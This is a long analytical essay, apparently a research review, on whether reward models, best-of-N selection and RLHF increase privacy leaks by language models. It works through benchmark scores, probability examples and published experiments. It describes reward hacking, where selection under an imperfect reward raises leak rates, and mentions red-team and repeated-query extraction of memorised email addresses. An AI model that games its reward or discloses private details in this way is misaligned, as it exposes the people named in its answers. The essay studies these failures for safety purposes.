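The leading models on RewardBench 2 score between 88 and 97 per cent on safety. To see how little that range would reveal, suppose that privacy makes up the same share of its safety items as of RMB's harmful prompts. This would be about 4 per cent, or 18 items out of 450. A reward model that got 95 per cent of the other 432 items right and all 18 privacy items wrong would have 410 correct answers, or 91 per cent. It would still be among the leading models. In general, if $p$ is accuracy on the privacy items and $q$ is accuracy on the rest,

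$$\text{safety score} = 0.04\,p + 0.96\,q$$

so going from no privacy items correct to all of them adds only four points. The 4 per cent is an assumption, as Malik and colleagues give no count of privacy items in their description of the benchmark.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.2 per cent on safety in RewardBench 2 but passed only 48.0 per cent of RMB's privacy lists. The model also averaged only 56.1 per cent across all of RMB's harmful categories, so most of the gap isn't specific to privacy. RMB often requires a reward model to rank two acceptable answers, which is harder than telling a refusal from a harmful answer. Still, a developer who saw only the RewardBench 2 score would have no reason to investigate further.

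RMB's scores are for models from 2024, most of which now have successors. RewardBench 2 has more recent results, but its single safety score can't show whether those successors do better on privacy.

### Leaks that these items do not test

Most of the safety items compare a refusal with a compliant answer to an openly harmful request. A reward model can score well on them by recognising a dangerous request and a refusal, without checking which details the compliant answer discloses. Some of RewardBench's refusals are especially easy to recognise because Lambert and colleagues inserted the same one-sentence apology for every XSTest prompt that no model had refused.

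Suppose a user asks for help with a retirement speech for a local teacher, and the answer mentions the street where she lives. The request is harmless, so the classifiers and human checkers that selected RMB's harmful prompts would probably have rejected it. It could appear among the helpfulness prompts, but for those GPT-4 was told to reward qualities such as accuracy and comprehensiveness, so the street name might even raise the answer's score.

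Testing whether reward models penalise repeating a secret from the prompt requires a different kind of item, in which the conversation contains something private and one of the answers reveals it. RewardBench's main sections use only single-turn prompts, so they can't test for leaks from earlier messages. RMB allows short conversations but selects them for harmful requests, not for secrets. PrivacyLens tests whether assistants reveal information to the wrong person, but it doesn't test reward models.

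Memorised records are even harder to include. GPT-4 labels RMB's answers by reading them, and no one can tell from the text alone whether an address was memorised. To label such an item, someone would have to check the policy's training data.

Developers could fill some of these gaps. Lambert and colleagues point out that users can add their own data to RewardBench's software to audit a particular property. To test for unprompted disclosure, a developer could run the retirement speech with and without the street name and check which version the reward model scores higher. The two versions would otherwise be identical, so length and tone could hardly explain a higher score for the version with the street name.

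### Accuracy and the trained policy

Even a good privacy benchmark might not predict how a policy behaves after training. Zhou and colleagues tested their benchmark, RMB, by having reward models choose the best of five answers and measuring the quality of the chosen answers on other benchmarks. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB generally chose better answers, and RMB's best-of-N scores usually predicted answer quality better than its pairwise scores. RewardBench's rankings corresponded poorly with the results.

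For harm, however, the outside test was AdvBench, a set of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers in general. It therefore does not specifically test whether a higher privacy score leads to fewer disclosures. Zhou and colleagues also did not run full reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results from best-of-N sampling and RLHF. The scores corresponded closely to best-of-N results but were less reliable for predicting RLHF results. A policy could do significantly worse if its reward model came from a different model family, so picking the highest-scoring reward model does not ensure a good policy.

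Accuracy also omits how far apart the scores are, which matters in training. Suppose two reward models each rank the protective answer first in eight of ten privacy pairs, so both have an accuracy of 80 per cent. In the two pairs each gets wrong, the first model puts the disclosing answer ahead by 0.1 and the second by 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the best policy's odds of disclosure by about 7, as with the colleague's number, but a lead of 1 multiplies them by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Even if training stopped well short of that, it would push much harder towards disclosure under the second model, though the benchmark would rate the two as equal.

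The answers in a benchmark also differ from those a reward model scores during training. They come from a fixed set of models, and a policy in training may start disclosing private information in ways that none of those answers do.

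## Best-of-N selection on a request for a phone number

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy, so any effect on disclosure comes from how the reward model ranks the N candidate answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a man's phone number. The selected answer was a phone number with 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal with 8, 16 or 32.

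The paper is mainly about protecting the people whose conversations are in the training data, rather than the people whom a chatbot's answers mention. Cho and Sun train their reward model under differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. The method includes no explicit penalty for phone numbers, so any tendency to penalise them had to come from the comparisons or from the underlying language model.

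The comparisons came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which also seemed to make OpenAssistant's v2 more cautious. Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 pairs and held out 8,000, including the phone-number conversation. In that conversation, the assistant has already given the man's home address and email address when the user asks for his phone number. In the chosen reply, the assistant says the number is not available, and in the rejected reply it gives one. The reward model may still have learned from similar pairs in the training set to favour replies that withhold information.

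The reward model was weak. Cho and Sun froze the weights of Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, and trained only a final layer with 2,049 parameters. Averaged over three training runs, the reward model agreed with the held-out labels 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The same Gemma model generated the candidates, half at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the model close to its most likely wording, and half at 0.8, which gives more varied answers. Cho and Sun attribute the switch to refusals to the size of the pool, because a small pool may contain no good refusal but a larger one probably does.

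If the reward model ranked every refusal above every number, a number could be selected at N = 4 only if all four candidates were numbers. Ignoring the difference in temperature, this would happen about 6 per cent of the time if Gemma answered this request with a number half the time, and about 41 per cent of the time if it did so 80 per cent of the time. So either Gemma usually wrote a number, or the reward model sometimes scored a number above a refusal, or the draw was unusual. Cho and Sun do not report the other candidates or any scores, so we can't tell which explanation is correct from this example.

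The selected numbers were also probably not real. Cho and Sun say that Gemma made them up, because the conversation contains no phone number. Gemma could still have memorised them from its training data, but both contain 555, which is customary in fictional American numbers. Selection therefore suppressed answers that looked like disclosures, and the example does not show whether it would have suppressed a real one. The refusals were full, polite sentences, while the answer at N = 4 was only a string of digits, so a reward model that did not penalise disclosure could have made the same choice on style. Cho and Sun offer this single prompt only as an illustration.

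### The leak rate after selection

In general, selection can suppress or promote leaks, depending on where the reward model ranks the leaking answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer to a given prompt leaks. Let $f_1(r)$ be the probability density of the reward among leaking answers, and $F(r)$ the probability that an answer, leaking or not, scores below $r$. Suppose the N answers are independent draws from the policy and no two scores tie.

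Take one candidate. The probability that it leaks and has a score within a small interval $dr$ around $r$ is $p\,f_1(r)\,dr$. It wins only if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which has probability $F(r)^{N-1}$. Multiplying the two, adding up over all possible scores and allowing for any of the N candidates to be the winner gives

$$P(\text{selected answer leaks}) = N\int p\, f_1(r)\, F(r)^{N-1}\, dr$$

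Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Let $\ell(u)$ be the share of leaks among answers at percentile $u$ of the reward model's scores, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. Then

$$P(\text{selected answer leaks}) = \int_0^1 \ell(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The chance that the selected answer leaks is a weighted average of the share of answers that leak at each score percentile, with higher percentiles getting more weight as N grows. At N = 16, about 56 per cent of selected answers come from the top 5 per cent of scores. Gui and colleagues study whether best-of-N picks correct answers, but their proof applies to any yes-or-no property, including whether an answer leaks.

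If leaking and clean answers have the same distribution of scores, $\ell(u)$ equals $p$ everywhere and the leak rate stays at $p$ for every N. This would happen if the reward model's scores did not depend on disclosure or on anything that tends to accompany it.

If leaks become more common towards the top of the ranking, the leak rate rises with N. In the extreme case, every leaking answer outscores every clean one. The user then sees a leak whenever the pool contains at least one, which has probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If leaks become less common towards the top, the leak rate falls. At that extreme, every clean answer outscores every leaking one, and the user sees a leak only when all N candidates leak, which has probability $p^N$. Every other ranking gives a result between the two:

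$$p^N \;\le\; P(\text{selected answer leaks}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1$ and N = 16, the lower limit is practically zero and the upper limit is 81.5 per cent, so the number of candidates is of little use for predicting a leak without the ranking. The upper limit is never more than $Np$, so best-of-16 can make a leak at most 16 times as likely, whereas the optimum of RLHF has no such cap.

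Best-of-N selection can change whether the output leaks only when some of the N samples leak and others do not. If a policy always leaks on one prompt in ten and never on the others, its average leak rate stays at 10 per cent for every N, however good the reward model is.

### Why a lower average score may not be enough

Best-of-N can select leaks too often at large N even when the reward model scores them lower on average than other answers. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen when the reward model's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly bad ones that the model has greatly overrated.

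Suppose, with invented figures, that clean answers have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Leaking answers make up 10 per cent of the total, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. A pairwise benchmark that compares random clean answers with random leaking ones would show only that the clean answer wins 67 per cent of the time. Yet about 25 per cent of the answers that score above 2 are leaks, as are about 65 per cent of those that score above 3. Only about one answer in 290 scores above 3, so the problem would be small at N = 4 and severe at N = 1,000.

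This could plausibly happen with privacy, because a reward model that saw few disclosures in training may score them erratically. Evidence from other subjects suggests such failures are uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In six of them, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the six used Eurus-RM-7B, which failed more than half of RMB's privacy lists. On the coding task, it did best with two candidates, and by N = 32 the answers it selected were correct 5.9 percentage points less often.

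Pairwise ranking accuracy was about as good as the paper's measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help. It is therefore a useful warning sign, although none of the five tasks concerned personal data.

### A reward for completeness

A reward model can promote leaks without rewarding personal data itself, if leaking answers have more of some other quality that it rewards. The following illustrative example uses invented figures.

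Suppose that 10 per cent of a policy's answers leak. Of the leaking answers, 80 per cent are complete, in the sense that they supply everything the user asked for. Of the clean answers, which include refusals and partial replies, 30 per cent are complete. As shares of all answers, this gives:

| | Complete | Incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Clean | 27% | 63% | 90% |
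| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one, and a random draw breaks ties. Because there are only two scores, the integral reduces to a sum of two terms. The selected answer is incomplete only if all N candidates are, which has probability $0.65^N$. In that case it leaks with probability 2/65, or 3.1 per cent. Otherwise the selected answer is a random complete one and leaks with probability 8/35, or 22.9 per cent. So

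$$P_N = \left(1-0.65^N\right)\frac{8}{35} + 0.65^N\,\frac{2}{65}$$

At N = 1, this gives back the original 10 per cent. At N = 4, $0.65^4$ is 0.1785, and the leak rate is

$$0.8215 \times 0.2286 + 0.1785 \times 0.0308 = 0.193$$

or 19.3 per cent. At N = 16, an incomplete answer almost never wins and the rate is 22.8 per cent. It can't go above 22.9 per cent, the share of leaks among complete answers. Selection has more than doubled the leak rate, even though the reward contains no information about privacy.

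### Adding a detector

An obvious remedy is to run a detector for personal data and rank every answer it flags below all the others. Suppose that the detector catches 90 per cent of leaks, whether or not they are complete, and never flags a clean answer. It misses 1 per cent of all answers: 0.8 per cent that are complete leaks and 0.2 per cent that are incomplete leaks. There are now three ranks:

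| Rank | Share of all answers | Leaks within the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged and complete | 27.8% | 2.9% |
| Unflagged and incomplete | 63.2% | 0.3% |
| Flagged | 9.0% | 100% |

The selected answer comes from the top rank unless all N candidates fall below it, which has probability $0.722^N$. It comes from the bottom rank only if the detector flags all N, which has probability $0.09^N$. The leak rate is therefore

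$$P_N = \left(1-0.722^N\right)\frac{0.008}{0.278} + \left(0.722^N-0.09^N\right)\frac{0.002}{0.632} + 0.09^N$$

The three terms contribute as follows, in percentage points:

| N | Complete leaks the detector missed | Incomplete leaks the detector missed | Flagged leaks | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 9.00 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.2% |
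| 16 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.9% |

The first few candidates help a great deal, because the pool soon contains at least one answer that the detector has not flagged. After N = 3, avoiding flagged answers brings almost no further gain. Selection still favours complete answers, and leaks that the detector missed are more likely to be complete than clean answers are. If the reward ignored completeness, the leak rate would settle at 1.1 per cent, the share of leaks among all unflagged answers. The preference for completeness raises it to 2.9 per cent.

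The detector is still well worth having, since without it the leak rate at N = 16 would be 22.8 per cent. But a developer who also used it to monitor the system would see the measured leak rate fall as N increased, while the true rate rose. Flagged answers reach the user 0.07 per cent of the time at N = 3 and less than 0.01 per cent at N = 4.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns in true quality as N grows. Quality may improve steadily, decline from the start, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. The paper calls improvement followed by decline reward hacking, and proposes setting N at the turning point. In this example that would be N = 3, after which leaks stop falling and begin to rise. To find the turning point, however, a developer needs true labels for the leaks that the detector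 misses. Answers are also less useful at N = 3, where only 62 per cent of those selected are complete, compared with more than 99 per cent at N = 16. A developer might reasonably accept the extra leaks at N = 16 if they were minor, but probably not if they were home addresses.

The size of the rise depends on which leaks the detector misses. Complete leaks may be easier to catch because they contain more recognisable details. If the detector caught 95 per cent of complete leaks and 70 per cent of incomplete ones, it would still catch 90 per cent overall, but the leak rate would settle at about 1.5 per cent. A detector that was worse at catching complete leaks than incomplete ones would do worse than the one in the main example. False alarms would matter too, since a detector that flagged a restaurant's number would rank useful answers last. Best-of-N does not change the policy's mix of answers,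 whereas training against an imperfect privacy reward can teach the policy to write more of the leaks that the reward misses.

### A leak in the pool and a leak in the answer

Research on memorisation often reports a different quantity, the probability that at least one of N samples contains the text in question. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) counts a training passage as extractable if the chance of generating it at least once in $n$ attempts exceeds a chosen threshold. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^n$, the formula that *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also uses. It is the upper limit on the leak rate under best-of-N, and the two can be far apart:

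| N | At least one candidate leaks | Selected answer leaks, completeness only | Selected answer leaks, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 22.8% | 2.9% |

The first column of percentages applies when someone can see every candidate, such as an attacker with access to the policy or an employee who reads the logs. The other columns matter to the person named in the answer when an ordinary user asks once and sees only the selected reply.

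*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 per cent with a single answer to 74.0 per cent with 10,000. These figures cover harm in general, not personal data, and best-of-10,000 would not necessarily show users a harmful answer 74 per cent of the time. A reward model that ranked harmful answers last would almost never select one if the pool also contained harmless answers.

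A low leak rate per answer gives less protection against a user who keeps asking. With the detector and N = 16, 2.9 per cent of selected answers leak. A user who asked the same question 20 times, with a fresh pool each time, would have about a 44 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak.

Whether best-of-N selection leaks a memorised record may depend mainly on how likely the model is to generate it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gives the example of a sequence with a probability of $10^{-21}$ per attempt, which would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95 per cent confidence. No realistic N would put such a record in the pool, so the reward model's score for it would not matter.

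### Evidence from actual reward models

A limited search found no measurement of how often best-of-N selects responses containing personal data when the reward model scores helpfulness. RMB's best-of-N test uses fixed lists of responses, so it shows whether a reward model can find the best answer but not how often a particular policy's leaks would reach a user. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) combines best-of-N with privacy, but like Cho and Sun's method, it protects the preference data used to train the reward model.

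The nearest experimental evidence concerns a reward for harmlessness. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), human testers tried to provoke harmful answers from several kinds of chatbot. They found this particularly difficult when the chatbot used rejection sampling, a form of best-of-N that here kept the answers a model scored as least harmful. This agrees with the direction of Cho and Sun's example, but the finding covers all kinds of attack together, including a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal data. It is also weak evidence about a reward model trained mainly to favour helpful answers, for which the completeness example would be more relevant.

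The missing measurement would not be hard to make. A researcher could draw $K$ answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and label each one for disclosure, using invented people whose details the policy has been given in a test database. With the answers sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the one in position $j$ is the best of N random draws from the pool with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

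The leak rate at that N is the sum of these probabilities over the leaking answers. Gui and colleagues use this method to estimate correctness. One pool of 32 labelled answers per prompt would give an estimate for every N from 1 to 32 without new sampling. It would not support a claim about N = 64, because a reward model's worst errors may be too rare to appear in a pool of 32.

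## General-preference RLHF and secrets placed in the prompt

Unlike best-of-N selection, RLHF changes which answers the policy writes, and researchers can measure its effect on disclosure by giving a model the same test before and after training. Li and colleagues did this with four open models and general-purpose human preference data. After RLHF, the models revealed private information from the prompt 12 per cent more often on average. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, and its first version, from April 2024, used the same test but reached a different conclusion about DPO.

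### How the models were trained

The four models were Llama-7B, from Meta, and three from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All started as base models, which continue text and have not been trained to act as assistants. The training data was about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset also used to train OpenAssistant's v2 and Cho and Sun's reward model. Anthropic collected it to make assistants helpful and harmless in general, not to teach them about privacy.

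Li and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model to imitate the chosen answers, without using the rejected ones. They then made two further versions of each fine-tuned model, one trained with DPO and the other with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy towards answers with higher reward-model scores. For PPO, they used a public reward model built on the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J-6B and trained on the same comparisons. It ranked 69 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, about as well as v2 did on HH-RLHF.

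This design separates the effect of imitating good answers from the effect of learning from comparisons. It also compares a method that uses a separate reward model with one that does not.

### The privacy test

The test comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test addresses the risk that one user enters private information into a conversation and another user later extracts it by querying the model with the same history. It covers 18 types of information, including phone numbers, home addresses, passwords and credit card numbers. The names and email addresses come from a public collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company, and the other details are random.

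Li and colleagues generated 100 items of each type, which gave 1,800 prompts. They describe the user as asking for secrecy, but in their printed example a system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions, declares that type of information private. A single user message then lists the details of four people and asks for one of them.

Many of the leaks the test counts would harm nobody, because the person asking also supplied the details. The leak rate is therefore a better measure of how often a model breaks a confidentiality rule than of how often it exposes someone.

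Li and colleagues also did not run the same prompts without the rule as a control, so their results can't show whether the rule had any effect. They sampled three answers per prompt but do not explain how they combined them. If they counted a prompt as a leak when any of its three answers leaked, a model that leaked in 60 per cent of independent answers would have a leak rate of 94 per cent.

### How large the rise was

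The 12 per cent is an average over the four models and both training methods. Li and colleagues' other averages suggest that it is a relative change rather than a number of percentage points, though they do not say which. For example, they report a 31 per cent improvement in machine ethics. The rate at which models failed to recognise that an action is wrong fell from 56.8 per cent to 38.3 after PPO and 40.3 after DPO. The average fall is 17.5 points, which is 31 per cent of 56.8. If the privacy figure works the same way, a model that leaked 80 per cent of the time before training would leak about 90 per cent of the time afterwards.

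The published paper gives the leak rates for each model only as a bar chart, without printed values. According to Li and colleagues, most of the rise came from PPO and DPO, after supervised fine-tuning. The first version does print its leak rates, though it covers only Pythia models and does not include the 1.4-billion-parameter one:

| Training | 70M | 160M | 410M | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
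| None (base model) | 17.4% | 10.0% | 34.6% | 82.4% | 91.7% |
| SFT | 0.7% | 1.8% | 47.9% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| DPO | 27.4% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 16.5% | 91.1% |

The two largest models leaked most of the time before any preference training. This is unsurprising because a base model continues text, and when a prompt lists numbers and then asks about one of them, the most likely continuation is that number. SFT and PPO added a few points of leakage, but on these figures their failure to remove the existing leakage matters more.

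The two smallest models leaked nothing after PPO, probably because they could no longer answer questions. Both scored zero on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness after PPO. The leak rate is the same whether a model refuses or cannot find the number, and Li and colleagues do not report refusals. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which uses the same kind of test on compressed language models, records leaks and refusals separately. The published version of the RLHF experiment leaves out models below 1.4 billion parameters because they did not follow answer formats reliably.

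The four results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model are all within two points of one another. With 1,800 prompts, sampling error alone is about ±1.3 points for each figure, so these differences may be noise. The six-point rise in the 2.8-billion-parameter model is less likely to be noise, but it came from supervised fine-tuning, and PPO added nothing. The published paper reports the opposite pattern.

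### Whether the preference data is to blame

In the published results, leakage rose under both DPO and PPO, so a defective reward model could not be the whole explanation. The cause would have to be something both methods share, such as the comparisons or the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

The first version weakens this argument. In it, DPO cut the leak rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 82.4 to 16.5 per cent using the same dataset. The model's score on the truthfulness test fell only from 36.8 to 34.1 per cent, so it still worked. At the time, Li and colleagues concluded that the problem could be solved without changing the data.

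The published paper does not discuss the reversal, which may be due to a difference in DPO's starting point. The published version states that DPO began from the fine-tuned model, whereas the first version presents SFT, PPO and DPO as three alternatives and does not say where DPO began. If it began from the base model, the two results describe different procedures. Either way, leakage rose in one version and fell sharply in the other after training on the same comparisons, so the data alone does not determine the outcome.

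### Compliance with the latest request

Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness comparisons make a model more likely to do what the user has just asked, without teaching it why privacy matters. The test puts the confidentiality rule and the user's request in conflict, with the rule first and the request last. If the comparisons rarely contain such a rule, a reward model can learn to give correct answers to simple questions high scores without learning when it should not.

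Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that following instructions can help or harm privacy. *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-3.5 revealed phone numbers, addresses and passwords despite a system message forbidding it, while GPT-4 protected all 18 types of information tested. In a different test, a user mentioned someone's private news, such as a divorce, and asked whether the model could tell another person. GPT-4 passed the news on more often than GPT-3.5 did, sometimes by drafting the message. *DecodingTrust* suggests that GPT-4 was following instructions more precisely in both cases. When the user instead asked whether it would be appropriate to tell the other person, neither model leaked the news in any of 100 attempts per condition.

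Another possibility is that training made the models more predictable, whatever it taught them about requests. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model's wording is more predictable, on prompts about toxicity, not privacy. For Llama-7B it fell from 6.38 to 5.72 after PPO and to 5.94 after DPO, and it fell for every other model too. The same increase in predictability could raise the leak rate of a model that already leaks most of the time.

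Suppose that training raises the odds of every answer to the power of 1.2, so that likely answers become likelier. A model that leaks 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. These become about 5.3 to 1, and the leak rate rises to 84 per cent. A leak rate of 20 per cent would fall to 16 per cent. If narrowing were the main cause, leakage should rise for types of information that the base model usually reveals and fall for those it usually withholds. Li and colleagues do not break their results down by type, so this remains untested.

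### Tracing the rise to particular comparisons

To find out which training examples were responsible, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z'_j$, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z'_j) = -\nabla_\theta L(z'_j)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

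Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions after $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the curvature of the loss, learning from the training example also reduces the loss on the test example, and the influence is negative. $H$ is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf.

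Each test example pairs an answer from before a training stage with one from after it. For PPO, the calculation uses the reward model's loss instead of the policy's, so it estimates which human comparisons shaped the reward model's preference between the two answers. Li and colleagues divide each influence by the largest one in absolute value, average over the training set and reverse the sign. This gives a contribution score between −1 and 1, and they interpret a positive score as a push toward the change they observed.

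The scores for privacy, reading the charts' values in the order of their labels, are:

| Model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.011 | 0.097 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Llama-7B | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

PPO and DPO score higher than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in seven of the eight comparisons. This fits the published finding that most of the rise came from PPO and DPO, and Li and colleagues regard such agreement as support for their method. The support is weak because each column uses a different loss and each score depends on the single most influential example in its own calculation, so a PPO score of 0.1 does not mean twice the effect of an SFT score of 0.05.

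The direction of the scores is also uncertain. The paper defines the answer from before training as the preferred one in each test pair. Taken literally, a positive score would mean that the training data favoured the earlier answer, the opposite of Li and colleagues' interpretation. This may only be an error in the description, but a reader would need to check the code to be sure.

Li and colleagues also show a few comparisons they hand-picked as likely to do damage. The privacy example asks how to keep information private online. The chosen answer begins by describing how much personal information is on the internet, while the rejected answer begins with advice not to publish it. Neither reveals anyone's details, so the pair provides no direct signal about disclosure. Li and colleagues propose removing harmful examples from the data, but they did not retrain a model without them, which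 would have been the most convincing test of their analysis.

### A stranger's number and a number in the prompt

In Cho and Sun's example from HH-RLHF, the response labelled as preferred withheld a man's phone number. Yet in the published experiment, training on comparisons from the same dataset made models more likely to reveal a phone number.

The two findings are compatible if the reward model prefers answers that the conversation supports. No phone number appeared in Cho and Sun's conversation, so the reply that gave one had no basis for it, and the reply that said the number was unavailable was also the more truthful. In Li and colleagues' test, the number was in the prompt, so repeating it was accurate and claiming not to have it would have been false. A reward model that had learned to value accuracy but had learned nothing about privacy could therefore favour withholding in the first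 situation and disclosure in the second.

The type of request may matter as well. Asking for a stranger's number resembles the harmful requests in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where a refusal often wins. Finding a number in a list resembles an ordinary reading exercise, where the right answer usually wins and a refusal looks like a failure. Comparisons in which a confidentiality rule makes the right answer unacceptable are probably rare in the dataset, so little would correct that habit. (A memorised record fits neither situation, since it comes from the policy's weights and not from the prompt.)

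Researchers could test these explanations on the reward model directly, which Li and colleagues did not do. They could write each prompt in two versions, $x_1$ with the confidentiality rule and $x_0$ without it, and have the reward model score the same disclosure $a$ and the same refusal $b$ under both. The effect of the rule is then

$$E = \big[r(x_1,a) - r(x_1,b)\big] - \big[r(x_0,a) - r(x_0,b)\big]$$

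Any constant that the reward model adds to every answer to a prompt cancels within each bracket. If $E$ is close to zero, the rule has little effect on the answers' relative scores, and the developer needs comparisons with and without a rule. If $E$ is clearly negative but the first bracket is still positive, the rule lowers the disclosure's relative score but the disclosure still ranks higher, so the developer needs a stronger penalty.

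### Evidence from newer models

Pythia and the first Llama models date from 2023, and none of the four models had more than 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, partly because *DecodingTrust* had suggested that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But on the test they borrowed, GPT-4 protected everything that GPT-3.5 leaked, unless the prompt included examples of an assistant disclosing such details. OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, so a model trained with RLHF can evidently do well on this test. The details of that training are not public, although *DecodingTrust* suggests that it may have specifically covered social security numbers, which GPT-3.5 protected better than most other types of personal information.

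A limited search found no repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The nearest recent evidence is in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares ordinary chat models with versions that developers converted into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One conversion method is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which uses no human comparisons. The privacy test again places private details in the prompt, sometimes with three examples of an assistant refusing to reveal such details or three of an assistant revealing them.

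| Examples in the prompt | Chat models leaked | After fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three refusals | 22.4% | 82.7% |
| Three disclosures | 96.5% | 88.2% |

The chat models mostly followed the examples in the prompt. After the conversion, the models leaked more than 80 per cent of the time with either set of examples, so the refusals lost most of their effect. Kini and colleagues describe the result for this method as a marginal gain in privacy, which is true only for the prompts with disclosures. With refusals in the prompt, leakage nearly quadrupled. The result shows that newer models can lose protective behaviour through training unrelated to privacy. It cannot show how current reward models score leaks, because this fine-tuning didn't use a reward model.

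## Reinforcement learning and memorised training data

In Li and colleagues' test, models could leak secrets by copying them from the prompt, but memorised records are stored in the policy's weights. Two experiments on how reinforcement learning affects such records measured different things, so their results only seem to disagree. Zhang and Mireshghallah measured how easily models reproduce records they have already memorised. They trained three chat models on factual questions and found that the models could then reproduce many more real email addresses. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, mainly measured whether models memorise new records during RLHF. They followed pieces of code through each stage and found that the final model reproduced almost none of its reward model's training data.

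### Factual questions and email addresses

Zhang and Mireshghallah collected names and work addresses from the Enron emails and sampled 200 pairs as targets. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions, none of which asked for an email address. The reward was the correctness rule described earlier, with no KL penalty. Before and after training, they asked each model for the 200 addresses by name, and for Enron addresses without naming anyone.

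| Model | Targets recalled, of 200 | Real addresses given when the request named nobody | Refusals when asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 (0.005) → 10 (0.050) | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 (0.050) → 27 (0.135) | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 (0.155) → 74 (0.370) | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, had the largest absolute rise in targets recalled, and Qwen3-8B had the largest relative rise. The three models come from different families and were trained on different data, so comparing them can't show that size caused the differences.

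Each request came in five phrasings, with ten sampled answers per phrasing. The scoring, read literally, counts an address as recalled if any of those 50 answers contained it. DeepSeek's score of 0.370 could therefore reflect an average leak rate per answer anywhere from 0.7 per cent, if each recalled address appeared in one answer, to 37 per cent, if each appeared in all 50. For the model before training, the range is 0.3 to 15.5 per cent. The results show that repeated requests could extract more addresses after training, but not how much more often a single answer leaks one.

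Zhang and Mireshghallah go too far in describing the training questions as free of any personal data. Their example asks for a named person's birthday, and a birth date is one of the quasi-identifiers in Lukas and colleagues' estimate. The birthday comes from Wikipedia, so training on it harms nobody, but the question resembles the later test in giving a name and asking for a fact about that person. If many of the 1,052 questions were like this, training exercised a skill close to the one that retrieves an address. Training on questions about rivers or chemical elements instead would show how much that matters.

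### Checking for guesses and inventions

A model could produce more correct addresses by guessing better. Zhang and Mireshghallah filtered out guessable addresses, but their list of six common patterns omits some that a model could plausibly try, such as an initial followed by a dot and a surname. With up to 50 attempts per person, a few correct guesses could still have passed the filter.

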